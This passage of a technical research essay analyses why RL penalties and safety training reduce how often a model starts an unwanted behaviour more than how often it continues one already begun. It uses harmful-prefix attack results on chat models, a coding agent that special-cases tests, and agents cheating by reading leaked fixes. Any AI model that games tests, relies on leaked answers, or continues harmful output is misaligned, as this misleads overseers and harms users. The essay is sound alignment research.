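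Their intervention is more informative. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more, in proportion to the gap between the two models' scores. After a harmful prefix of four tokens, this reduced the unsafe rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, and results on most ordinary benchmarks changed by only a point or two. The method can only amplify differences that already exist between the models, so safety training seems to have pushed predictions after the fourth token towards recovery, though often not far enough to produce it. The fifth token is still early in an answer, and the method might do less after 500 tokens.

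Bach and colleagues used longer prefixes, which supplied a full target sequence, and measured unsafe rates before and after further training to suppress tokens that the base model favors on harmful text. The rate fell from 23.0% to 0.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen-3-8B-Instruct.

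The 96.1% is hard to reconcile with a result from Pang and colleagues, who found that the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave unsafe answers 1.0% of the time without their "Sure!" prefix and 2.0% with it. The two tests used different model sizes, prefixes, requests and judges, so we can't tell which difference explains the gap. The generic prefix may have been too weak to make this model start an unsafe answer. Llama-2 chat also scored 23.0% here but between 42% and 57% in the original experiments, so rates from different papers aren't directly comparable.

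### Whether a small divergence means unchanged behaviour

A low divergence at later tokens is often read as proof that training left continuation alone. The earlier example, in which a small chance of recovery at each of 100 positions added up to a large one, is a reason to doubt this. A standard result in information theory, Pinsker's inequality, says how large the hidden change could be:

| P_after(harm) − P_before(harm) | ≤ √(D/2)

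D is the total KL divergence between the two models over the whole continuation, in nats. It is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over continuations that the trained model writes. If the average is 0.001 per token, which would look like zero on most graphs, D is 0.3 over 300 tokens, and the inequality allows the probability of a harmful outcome to change by up to 39 percentage points. To rule out a change of more than 5 points, the average would have to be below about 0.00002 per token. Bach and colleagues measured values around 0.5 at the later positions.

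The inequality gives only an upper limit, and the true change may be far smaller. The published curves also track the trained model's predictions on fixed harmful answers rather than on text it would write itself. If the model would abandon the harmful answer at some point, the curve beyond that point shows its predictions after text it would not have written.

Experiments on mathematics show that a few changed tokens can decide the outcome. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models (a symmetric measure related to KL divergence) was near zero at more than 83% of token positions under one training recipe, and at more than 98% under a more constrained one. When the base model wrote solutions with a small fraction of the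 tokens taken from the trained model, accuracy gradually rose to the trained model's level. Swapping a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's solutions brought accuracy back down.

The average divergence in these experiments was highest at the start of an answer, as in the safety studies, although the model wasn't being trained to refuse. But individual solutions had large differences throughout. A penalty could plausibly also change a behaviour at a few points where the model might abandon it, and leave the rest unchanged. Averaging over many answers would obscure these points because their positions differ from answer to answer.

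A high divergence at later tokens is ambiguous too, since it may reflect only a change of wording. *FalseReject* (2025) reports results for Qwen-2.5-7B after supervised training on structured reasoning about requests that models tend to refuse unnecessarily. The trained model diverged more from its base model at later tokens than the official chat version did. That alone doesn't show that it recovers from harmful prefixes more often.

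Models also appear to retain information about harmfulness that doesn't show in their next words. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. A linear classifier using the model's internal activations at that marker could distinguish harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. Inserting the marker also often made the model refuse, and adding an extra assistant turn restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% after 500 harmful tokens. These models could still recognize what they were writing. But the marker also signals the start of an answer, where safety training has its strongest effect, so the result is also compatible with shallow alignment.

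### Why chat models don't isolate a penalty

None of the safety experiments above measures the effect of a reinforcement learning penalty. Developers usually train chat models with both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that people or other models rate higher. Qi and colleagues note that the training procedure for Llama-2 chat isn't public.

The OLMo 3 checkpoints suggest that the mixture of training stages matters a lot. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the unsafe rate on one benchmark was 39.0% for the 7B base model and 3.0% after the supervised stage of the Instruct version. The rate rose during direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without sampling new ones, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 3.9%. Most of the reduction from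 the base model had therefore happened before reinforcement learning began. If Llama-2 chat developed in a similar way, the concentration of changes in its first tokens may come largely from imitating refusals.

The clearest before-and-after comparison, by Pang and colleagues, involved no reinforcement learning. Supervised refusal training usually shows the model harmful requests followed by refusals, and never a harmful answer that it should abandon. A penalty also acts on the later tokens of any harmful answers the model still writes. If the model writes enough of these answers before it becomes unlikely to start them, a penalty could reduce its tendency to continue a harmful answer more than supervised training does.

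## Why the gradient rarely reaches later steps

A penalty can train a model to abandon a behaviour only through outputs in which the model has already begun it. Coverage and saturation limit how much training these outputs provide. Coverage is how often training samples reach states where the behaviour is under way. Saturation is the shrinking of the gradient on a choice that the model already makes almost every time.

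### Coverage

Reinforcement learning is on-policy when the model trains on outputs it has just written. The LeetCode runs by Wong and colleagues were on-policy, with 256 new answers at each step. A coding agent that starts a special case in 20% of its answers and finishes 90% of those would produce about 46 finished special cases per batch of 256. If it started one in only 0.2% of answers and still finished 90% of those, it would produce about one every two batches on average. At a start rate of 0.002%, it would produce one in just over 200 batches.

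Qi and colleagues describe the same problem in safety training. A model that has learned to always open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so training can hardly penalise it for relying on the refusal alone. They offer this argument as a likely reason for shallow alignment but do not test it separately.

Some algorithms partly compensate for rare samples. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is converted into an advantage:

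advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the unpenalised answers in a group all score equally well, a penalised answer has an advantage of −1 when half the group is penalised and about −3.9 when it is the only one penalised out of 16. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) note in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* that GRPO therefore punishes errors more heavily on prompts where most answers succeed. But a group with no penalised answers provides no gradient against the behaviour. At a total rate of 0.18%, about 97% of groups of 16 contain no penalised answers.

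### Saturation

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the model samples a token that had probability π, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − π. A penalty's gradient on that logit is therefore multiplied by 0.5 if the token had a probability of 50%, but by only 0.001 if it had a probability of 99.9%.

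Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that this also holds inside the network. They prove that the gradient from a single token lies between two bounds at every layer, both proportional to 1 − π, assuming that no layer amplifies or shrinks signals without limit. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, the measured gradients were also roughly proportional to 1 − π.

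*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines training a model only on its wrong answers. In its analysis, penalising a token changes that token's logit in proportion to −π(1 − π), where π is the token's probability, and raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose that after `return` the coding agent gives `False` a probability of 95%, `True` 4% and everything else 1%. Penalising `False` then mostly helps `True`, but π(1 − π) is only 0.0475, compared with 0.25 if `False` had a probability of 50%.

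Zhu and colleagues regard the small updates to confident tokens as an advantage, because wrong answers contain a lot of ordinary grammar that the model should keep. They also approve of updates stopping once the model consistently avoids a mistake. Both properties are drawbacks for a developer who wants to make a behaviour less likely to continue once it has started.

Penalties can still change results a great deal, even though their gradients on confident tokens are weak. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only by penalising its wrong answers raised its accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 63.2% to 75.7%, almost as high as the 76.3% from ordinary GRPO. But the weak gradients affect which choices a penalty changes.

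### A model with two steps

Treating the special case as two yes-or-no choices shows most simply how coverage and saturation interact. The agent starts with probability p and, if it starts, finishes with probability q. It receives a penalty c only if it does both, so stopping halfway earns the same reward as never starting. If starting alone triggered the penalty, there would be no gradient on q. The expected reward is J = −c·p·q.

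Each choice has its own logit, which for a yes-or-no choice is the same as its log-odds. Raising the onset logit by a small amount raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount, and the same rule holds for q. The gradients are therefore

onset: ∂J/∂(logit of p) = −c · p(1 − p) · q

continuation: ∂J/∂(logit of q) = −c · p · q(1 − q)

The ratio of the onset gradient to the continuation gradient is (1 − p)/(1 − q). With p = 0.5 and q = 0.95, the onset logit falls ten times as fast as the continuation logit.

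In the continuation gradient, the factor p represents coverage and 1 − q represents saturation. The onset gradient also contains p, so rare starts slow both changes equally. If coverage were the only factor, two probabilities that began equal would stay equal. Saturation separates them by letting onset fall first. Once onset is low, so few samples reach the second choice that continuation has little chance to catch up.

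We can work out exactly where training leads under gradient flow, an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. The two probabilities then change at the rates

dp/dt = −c · p²(1 − p)² · q

dq/dt = −c · p · q²(1 − q)²

Dividing one equation by the other removes both time and the size of the penalty:

dp / [p(1 − p)²] = dq / [q(1 − q)²]

Integrating both sides shows that F(p) − F(q) stays constant throughout training, where

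F(x) = ln( x/(1 − x) ) + 1/(1 − x)

If p starts at 0.5 and q at 0.95, F(p) is 2 and F(q) is 22.94, so F(p) − F(q) is −20.94. This difference stays constant during training. When p has fallen to 0.001, F(p) is −5.91, so F(q) must be 15.04, and q is still about 0.92. If q starts at 0.6 instead, it falls to about 0.0025 by the same point.

The table gives the result for other starting values. In every row, onset falls from 50% to 0.1%, a fall of 6.9 in log-odds.

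| Continuation before | Continuation after | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 60% | 0.25% | 6.4 |
| 80% | 7% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 71% | 1.3 |
| 95% | 92% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.1 |

Whether continuation stays high under a penalty thus depends mostly on how likely it was initially, with a sharp change between 80% and 90%. The coding agent starts with an onset of 20% and a continuation of 90%. When the penalty has lowered onset to 0.2%, continuation has fallen to 82%, which is close to the result for the invented agent whose onset alone fell.

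Longer training would eventually lower continuation too, but by the time the probability of continuing (q) fell from 0.95 to 0.5, the probability of starting (p) would be about 2 in a billion. Reaching that point takes hundreds of thousands of times as long as lowering p to 0.001.

If coverage were good, saturation would only delay the fall in q. If every training sample began with the special case already half-written, q would fall from 0.95 to 0.5 in about 2% of the time ordinary training takes to lower p to 0.001.

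Real continuations consist of many tokens, which makes the imbalance worse. Suppose the agent has ten chances to back out and does so at each one 0.5% of the time. It finishes about 95% of the special cases it starts, but each of the ten choices is more saturated than a single choice at 95% would be. If each has its own logit, the overall continuation probability falls only about a tenth as fast as it would with a single choice.

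### The route and the destination

High continuation results from how training proceeds. As the earlier comparison of KL divergences suggested, it doesn't maximise the full objective. With β as the weight on the KL term, the objective is highest when each output's original probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If β is set so that the coding agent's total rate falls to 0.18%, onset at this optimum is 2.6% and continuation is 6.9%. Continuation falls further than onset, even in log-odds.

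Gradient training follows the steepest slope at the moment, which early in training leads towards starting the behaviour less often. The KL term does little to correct this in many current recipes because, as Zhu and colleagues note, developers training models to reason often make its coefficient β very small or leave the term out.

The same two obstacles appear in the general theory of policy gradients. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (2021) gives the gradient on an action's logit for a policy with a separate logit for every action in every state. This gradient is proportional to how often the policy visits the state, times the action's probability, times how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. For finishing a special case, these factors are p, q and −c(1 − q), and their product is the continuation gradient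 above.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a distribution mismatch coefficient to describe how hard it is for a policy to explore. The coefficient is large when training rarely visits states that matter for the score. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the gradient is at least as large as a product containing

(1 / mismatch coefficient) × (lowest probability of the best action in any state) × (shortfall from the best possible score)

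A continuation test measures the score from states where the special case is already under way, whereas training starts from the plain prompt. The mismatch coefficient is then on the order of 1/p, and the best action, stopping, has probability 1 − q. The lower bound on the gradient therefore shrinks as either p or 1 − q shrinks. The true gradient can be larger than this bound, but in the two-step model the continuation gradient has exactly these factors.

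### A theory of shallow alignment based on saturation

Lyu and colleagues use saturation to explain why safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. Their starting point is a property that they call autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of texts if, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε:

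P_base(y_{t+1} | x, y₁, …, y_t) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

They assume that once a refusal or a harmful answer is under way, the base model assigns nearly all the probability to one continuation.

The softmax Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each next-token probability changes when each logit changes. Lyu and colleagues prove that, after position t_c, the sum of its squared entries, a measure of its overall size, is less than 2ε. This sum equals the sum of the matrix's squared eigenvalues. The eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares is no more than their plain sum, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squared token probabilities. If one token has a probability above 1 − ε, the plain sum is less than 1 − (1 − ε)², and therefore less than 2ε.

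If changing the weights moves the logits at a rate of at most C, it moves late next-token probabilities at a rate of at most C√(2ε). The theorem extends this to many steps of gradient descent. Each step may make the model slightly less certain about late tokens, which may slightly increase the gradient there. If the learning rate is low enough for the number of steps, late predictions stay close to those of the base model. Training therefore acts mainly on the early tokens that decide between refusing and answering.

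The assumption of near-certainty is much stronger than the measurements support. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and these levelled off around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the bound on the Jacobian is 1, which holds for every possible set of probabilities, so the theorem adds no constraint. Lyu and colleagues accept that the data support only a weaker version of their assumption.

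For a penalty, the probability of finishing the behaviour in any wording may matter more than the probability of the exact next token. A model can be unsure how to word the next line of a special case and still be almost certain to finish it. In the two-step model, suppose that finishing can begin with any of several tokens, whose probabilities add up to q. The average gradient on each token's logit is −c·p(1 − q) times that token's probability. The factor 1 − q is close to zero when the model is almost certain to finish, so saturation can be severe even if each wording has a probability of only 10%.

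The theorem also covers only supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), so it doesn't directly apply to a penalty on the model's own outputs. DPO trains against the harmful answers in its stored pairs, even when the model would never write any. Its results can be shallow because of saturation, but not because the model has stopped producing harmful samples. A penalty on the model's own outputs has both problems, so the imbalance could be larger than saturation alone would suggest.

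Bach and colleagues proposed a different explanation in the 2025 version of their paper. They argue that early tokens in an answer receive stronger gradients because they have shorter chains of dependencies and influence everything after them, while the signal for later tokens decays. This is less convincing as a general account, because in a transformer the gradient from a late token passes through the same number of layers as the gradient from an early one, and the policy gradient formula does not give early positions more weight.

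The two explanations also differ on what should happen when a model decides late. If position is the cause, training should still mainly change the first tokens, whereas saturation should lead to the largest changes wherever the model is undecided. In *ShallowDefend*, the divergence peaked near a decision that came after a long assessment, which fits saturation better.

### Which tokens reinforcement learning changes

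Studies of mathematical reasoning can test whether reinforcement learning leaves confident choices unchanged. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving competition problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, which means the most likely token had a probability of at least 99.8%. A fifth were above 0.672, about as uncertain as a 60/40 choice between two tokens. These uncertain tokens were often words such as "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in different directions, while the confident ones were often word endings and fragments of code or formulas.

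Reinforcement learning mostly changed the entropy of tokens that were already uncertain before training. Wang and colleagues then trained models using gradients from only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. Compared with training on all tokens, this worked about as well for the 8-billion-parameter model and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's scores on two competition tests by 7.7 and 11.0 points. Training on only the other 80% worked much worse.

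In the coding example, the decision to write a special case is like an uncertain token, and `return False` after `if x == 7:` is like a code fragment that the model predicts with near certainty. This study didn't involve penalising a behaviour, so the comparison only suggests where a penalty would act.

The Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* found a similar pattern. Where the trained model's predictions stayed the same, the base model had mostly been confident. The more constrained training recipe made large changes mainly where the base model had been uncertain, while the looser recipe, DAPO, also changed some confident predictions.

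One cause of the difference is clipping, which limits how far a single batch can move a token's probability. When the team trained a smaller model with two upper limits, the higher limit led to more changes at positions where the base model had been confident. A higher limit lets the probability of an unlikely token rise further when that token leads to a good result. Such tokens could include the first words of a recovery from a penalised behaviour.

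Even where training changed predictions a lot, the trained model's most likely token had still been among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases under DAPO and over 90% under the constrained recipe. Ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore seldom make recovery the most likely next step unless it was already a likely one. *Rebellious Student* (2026) shows that this limit isn't fixed. Its variant of reinforcement learning made tokens with a base probability below 0.1% the model's most likely choice more than ten times as often as the comparison methods did.

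The number of updates per batch also affects which tokens dominate the gradient. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) examines why some researchers got better results by concentrating on uncertain tokens, while Yang and colleagues got them by reducing the influence of unlikely ones. Yang and colleagues updated their model twice on each batch, and the experiments in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* used 16 updates. Unlikely tokens dominate the gradient when there are few updates, as expected from the factor 1 − π. After many updates, their probabilities have drifted so far that clipping removes them from training, and more likely tokens dominate.

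Saturation should therefore make penalties lower the start of a behaviour more than its continuation, most clearly when training uses each batch only once or twice. Wong and colleagues used each batch once. Reusing batches more could shift some of the penalty's effect to the continuation, although a token with 99.9% probability still has a very small gradient of its own.

### Penalties that depend on confidence

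A developer might try to counteract saturation by penalising confident mistakes more heavily. Xu and colleagues did this for mathematics. They compare the probability of a whole wrong answer under the current model with its probability before reinforcement learning, and strengthen the penalty if it has risen. With c for the logarithm of that ratio and α for an adjustable strength, they multiply the penalty by

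1 + α · ln(1 + eᶜ)

Wrong answers that had become much more likely during training accumulated under ordinary GRPO, and the new penalty improved results for all three models tested. It would probably do little for a continuation that was already near-certain before training, because a continuation that has stayed as likely as it was doesn't count as a confident mistake under this measure.

In the two-step model, the multiplier applies to the whole answer, so it increases the onset and continuation gradients by the same factor. Training is faster, but F(p) − F(q) is still constant, so q ends at the same value for any given p. The same is true of a larger c and of the extra weight GRPO gives to rare failures.

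To change the outcome, the penalty has to treat individual tokens differently. Unlikelihood training does this by minimising −log(1 − π), where π is the probability of an unwanted token. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the gradient on that token's logit is then proportional to π, so it is largest for the most confident choices. At a probability of 95%, it is 20 times as large as the policy gradient, which is proportional to π(1 − π).

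However, most confident tokens in a bad output are harmless. *Negative Self-Distillation* warns that this kind of penalty affects function words and punctuation most and makes the model's writing less fluent. A developer would need to identify the tokens that continue the behaviour. If the unwanted tokens come only from the model's own outputs, the penalty still cannot reach them unless the model starts the behaviour.

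### Shared weights

The main weakness of the two-step model is that it gives onset and continuation separate parameters. In a real network, the same weights produce every token, so an update that makes `if x == 7:` less likely may also change the probability of `return False` afterwards. Such side effects can be larger than the direct effect. Yang and colleagues updated a model using only the tokens in their training batches with probabilities below 0.25. This changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating on those higher-probability tokens directly.

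So a confident continuation could become less likely even if its own gradient is small, because the model receives strong gradients for starting the behaviour. The size of the drop would presumably depend on how similarly the network represents the two steps. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes an unwanted version of this effect, in which penalising certain tokens in wrong answers also makes correct answers less likely. It uses the network's internal representations of the answers to identify the tokens responsible.

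Even modest sharing between onset and continuation would change the two-step results. Suppose that, in addition to the direct gradient, every change in the onset log-odds moves the continuation log-odds by 10% as much. When onset falls from 50% to 0.1%, a continuation probability that began at 95% ends at about 82%, compared with 92% without sharing. With 30% sharing, it ends at about 28%.

Sharing can also work in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues found that, among tokens that training was supposed to make more likely, slightly fewer than half of those with a probability above 0.75 rose after an update. Updates meant for other tokens had apparently overwhelmed these tokens' own small gradients. A penalised continuation could become more likely for the same reason, so the two-step model can't be used to predict the size or direction of the transfer.

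## When the penalty is already incurred

The two-step model assumed that an agent escapes the penalty if it stops halfway through a special case, but many scoring rules don't work that way. If a monitor flags the comment that announces the trick, the agent has lost the points before it decides whether to write `return False`, and nothing it writes afterwards changes the score. Young builds a general theory around this situation and concludes that standard training objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well they are optimised.

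### Expected harm as the model writes

The theory starts from h_t, the expected harm of the finished output given its first t tokens. Suppose a finished special case has harm 1 and anything else has harm 0, and the coding agent starts a special case 20% of the time and finishes 90% of those. Before the agent writes anything, the expected harm is 0.18. The expected harm rises to 0.9 if the agent starts a special case and falls to 0 if it doesn't, so the average weighted by probability is still 0.18. After a start, the expected harm moves to 1 if the agent finishes the special case and to 0 if it doesn't, and the weighted average is still 0.9.

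A quantity whose next value equals its present value on average is called a martingale:

E[ h_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1} ] = h_{t−1}

The harm of the finished output is therefore the initial expectation plus a series of changes, one per token, that are uncorrelated with each other. This allows Young to split the gradient of expected harm by position. The part that comes from token t is

G_t = E[ Cov( h_t , ∇ log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ) ]

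The covariance is over the possible next tokens, and the outer average is over prefixes that the model writes. The gradient can be large when some tokens lead to much more harm than others, but the covariance is zero when every token leads to the same expected harm. With one logit for each of the agent's two choices, the formula gives q · p(1 − p) for starting and p · q(1 − q) for finishing. These are the gradients from the two-step model without the factor −c.

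Young calls the average squared change at a position its harm information:

I_t = E[ (h_t − h_{t−1})² ]

The sum of harm information over all positions equals the variance of harm across outputs. The size of G_t is at most a constant times the square root of I_t, where the constant depends on how strongly the weights affect token probabilities. For the coding agent, harm information is 0.130 at the start of the special case and 0.018 at the finish, so 88% of it comes from the decision to start.

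### The harm horizon

The harm horizon is the position after which nothing the model writes changes the harm score. After it, h_t is constant, so the covariance is zero and later positions contribute nothing to the gradient. If the monitor flags the opening comment, the horizon is at that comment. Finishing and backing out then incur the same penalty, so the penalty does not push the model towards either.

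The gradient is zero only on average, because each flagged output still makes whatever the agent wrote less likely. If the agent finishes 95% of the special cases it starts, a flagged finish lowers the continuation logit by 0.05 times the penalty and a flagged recovery raises it by 0.95 times the penalty, so nineteen finishes cancel one recovery. A training run with few starts may not have that ratio, so continuation can become more or less likely by chance.

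Young's theorem is correct, but it applies only if the score is settled early. Young's example is a response whose harmfulness depends on whether it begins with a refusal. This could be because the scorer ignores everything after the opening, or because the model nearly always finishes what it starts. The definition of the horizon covers both cases, because it considers only outputs that the model produces. But a language model gives every token some probability, so its tendency to finish what it starts never settles the score completely. The difference between the two cases matters for which model the objective favours.

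### The model that the objective favours

Young's standard objective is to minimise

λ · E[Harm(y)] + KL( P ‖ P₀ )

A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding harm. This is the earlier KL objective with λ in place of 1/β, and its optimum, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), is the same reweighting of the original model's outputs:

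P*(y | x) = P₀(y | x) · exp(−λ · Harm(y)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the score as the evidence. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) relies on the same optimum.

Dividing by the probability of a prefix gives the same rule for everything after it:

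P*(rest | x, prefix) ∝ P₀(rest | x, prefix) · exp(−λ · Harm(prefix and rest))

This formula doesn't include the probability of reaching the prefix, so at the optimum, a harmful continuation is less likely than a harmless one by the same factor whether the model writes the prefix often or almost never. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) breaks the optimum down further, into an adjustment for each token that depends on the scores still achievable after that token and the divergence needed to achieve them.

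Suppose that the coding agent starts a special case with probability p = 0.5 and finishes with probability q = 0.95, and that λ is 5. A harm of 1 then multiplies an output's probability by exp(−5), or about 0.0067. Before rescaling:

- The agent never starts, with weight 0.5.
- It starts and stops, with weight 0.025 if stopping avoids the penalty and 0.00017 if starting already incurs it.
- It starts and finishes, with weight 0.0032 in either case.

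If stopping avoids the penalty, the weights add up to 0.5282. Onset is 0.0282/0.5282, or about 0.053, and continuation is 0.0032/0.0282, or about 0.11. If starting incurs the penalty, the weights of both outcomes that involve a start shrink by the same factor, so onset falls to about 0.0067 and continuation stays at 0.95.

In general, the log-odds of continuation fall by λ times the extra harm of finishing compared with stopping. The fall is 5 if stopping avoids the penalty and 0 if it doesn't. Even after a fall of 5, the probability can stay high if it started close to 1. For example, an agent that used to finish 99.99% of its special cases would still finish 98.5% of them.

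The table also shows the result of gradient training in the two-step model. Training stops when finished special cases are as rare as in the best model under the same rule. The equations for this training leave out the KL term.

| | Onset | Continuation | Finished special cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Best model, stopping avoids the penalty | 5.3% | 11% | 0.6% |
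| Best model, starting incurs the penalty | 0.67% | 95% | 0.6% |
| Gradient training, stopping avoids the penalty | 0.65% | 93% | 0.6% |

Gradient training under a rule that lets the agent avoid the penalty by stopping leads to almost the same continuation probability as the best model has under a rule that penalises starting regardless. A continuation test couldn't tell these two agents apart, although continuation stayed high for different reasons. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach it. When starting incurs the penalty, the target includes a continuation probability of 95%, so better optimisation won't lower it. When stopping avoids the penalty, the target is 11% and training hasn't reached it. Young's claim that the objective can't produce deep alignment is right in the first case but wrong in the second, where continuation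 stays high because of the path that training takes.

However, the objective favours the deeper solution only slightly. Zhang (2026) states in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that the gap in the objective between any model and the optimum is proportional to the KL divergence between them. In the example, the quantity to be minimised is 2.38 before training, 0.68 for the gradient-trained agent and 0.64 for the best possible agent. The trained agent has made 97% of the possible improvement but still finishes 93% of the special cases it starts. A developer who watched only the objective would therefore have little reason to continue training.

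With the KL term, longer training would eventually bring continuation down to 11%. But once onset is below 1%, the continuation logit moves hundreds of times more slowly than the onset logit did at first. Without a KL term, an agent that never starts a special case gets a perfect score whatever it would do after starting one, so the path of training alone determines continuation.

### What averaging over the model's own outputs hides

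Young shows that, for small λ, the KL divergence from the original model at each position is at most proportional to λ² times that position's harm information. Predictions at positions with little harm information therefore stay close to the original model's on average. But the average covers only prefixes that the model writes itself, so a position can have little harm information because the model seldom reaches it.

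Suppose a penalty cuts the coding agent's onset from 20% to 0.2% but leaves continuation at 90%. Harm information at the finishing step then falls a hundredfold, from 0.018 to 0.00018. But once the agent has written `if x == 7:`, its next choice still decides whether the output is harmful, and the variance of harm at that point remains 0.09.

The same distinction affects how well the theory explains shallow alignment, because Qi and colleagues measured divergence on fixed harmful answers, but Young's result is about averages over the model's own outputs.

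In the example, when stopping avoids the penalty, the best model's divergence averaged over its own outputs is 0.48 at the start of the special case and 0.12 at the finish, which fits Young's account. On a fixed text in which the special case has already begun, the divergence at the finish is 2.3, so a graph like the one by Qi and colleagues would rise after the start. The fall they observed therefore suggests either that the score was settled early or that training stopped well short of the optimum, and the graph doesn't show which. Lyu and colleagues' explanation, based on near-certain continuations, doesn't require the score to be settled.

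Young lists several limits, and some of them matter for penalties:

- **Small λ.** At λ = 5, the approximation for small λ overstates the average divergence at the start of the special case almost sixfold. An appendix offers a formula without this restriction, which multiplies each token's probability by exp(−λh_t), but it leaves out the divergence that later tokens will require. Applied to the trained agent's own expected harm, it would put onset at 36% when the exact answer is 5.3%.
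- **Separate parameters for each position.** The main result assumes these, and an appendix extends it to shared weights. Training at early positions can then change late ones too, but Young predicts that such changes won't make the model recover more often. The supporting proof shows only that they are uncorrelated with harm. Beyond the horizon harm is constant, so it is uncorrelated with everything, including a large increase in recovery.
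- **One prompt and one turn.** Different prompts can have different horizons, and the theory has no way of combining them. It also doesn't cover an agent that recovers in a later turn.

Young suggests testing the prediction about shared weights by measuring divergence and recovery together at late positions. The paper reports no experiments.

### Where in the output to charge the penalty

A developer can choose what the penalty applies to, but usually can't choose how likely the model was, before training, to finish the behaviour. The next table gives the exact optimum under four penalty rules, for the same agent and λ.

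| What incurs the penalty | Onset | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing | 5.3% | 11% |
| Starting | 0.67% | 95% |
| Starting (half) and finishing (the other half) | 1.0% | 61% |
| Starting (in full) and finishing (in full again) | 0.04% | 11% |

Only the penalty for finishing lowers continuation at the optimum. A penalty for starting slows that reduction during training, because onset falls faster and the model then produces fewer starts to learn from. In the two-step model, when onset reaches 0.1%, continuation is about 94% if starting and finishing are both penalised in full, compared with 92% if only finishing is penalised.

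#### The whole output

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for coding agents that repair bugs in real software projects. Some agents cheated by finding the published repair, for example by installing a newer release of the package and reading its source code. When a grading model confirmed that an agent had relied on an outside or leaked answer, the whole attempt received zero reward. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. The project also removed leaked solutions from the training environments and blocked network access, so the penalty only partly explains the low rate.

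Under this rule, downloading the newer release doesn't necessarily settle the agent's score. An agent that then ignores the release and works from the bug report might not count as having depended on it. But confirmed cheating and honest failure both score zero, so stopping improves the score only if the agent then passes the tests honestly.

#### The first offence

Xiaomi's training software can also stop an attempt as soon as a rule detects an offence and set the attempt's outcome reward to zero. This saves computation, but the model never writes anything after the offence, so there is no continuation to train on. The effect on continuation is the same as penalising only the start.

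Labels can also determine a score at the first error, regardless of what follows. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a model to find the first error in a mathematical solution, and treats every extension of an erroneous opening as erroneous. That is reasonable for locating errors, but a penalty based directly on the label would be the same for a solution that corrects its mistake as for one that builds on it.

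In *Save the Good Prefix*, by contrast, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for the first error only in solutions whose final answer is wrong. They give partial reward to an opening that precedes the error and none to the rest. A solution that makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer still earns full reward, so the model has an incentive to correct mistakes even though the penalty starts at the first error.

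They protect the opening because it is often useful. Of 3,000 incorrect solutions, 88% contained at least one correct step, and the correct opening made up 34% of the solution on average. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed all 32 attempts from scratch but succeeded at least once when it continued from a correct opening of one of those failures. In the coding example, a similar rule would spare the agent's honest work before the special case and penalise what it wrote from the comment onwards, unless the agent backed out and finished the task properly.

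#### Each offending segment

When each segment is scored separately, what a model does after its first offence still affects its reward. *Know When to Stop* (2026) splits a model's reasoning at each point where the model reaches a candidate answer, then gives positive credit to segments that end in a correct answer and negative credit to those that end in a wrong one. A model that switches from a wrong answer to the right one therefore earns credit for the switch, whatever came before it. The equivalent for the coding agent would be to penalise the lines that build a special case and reward the lines that remove one.

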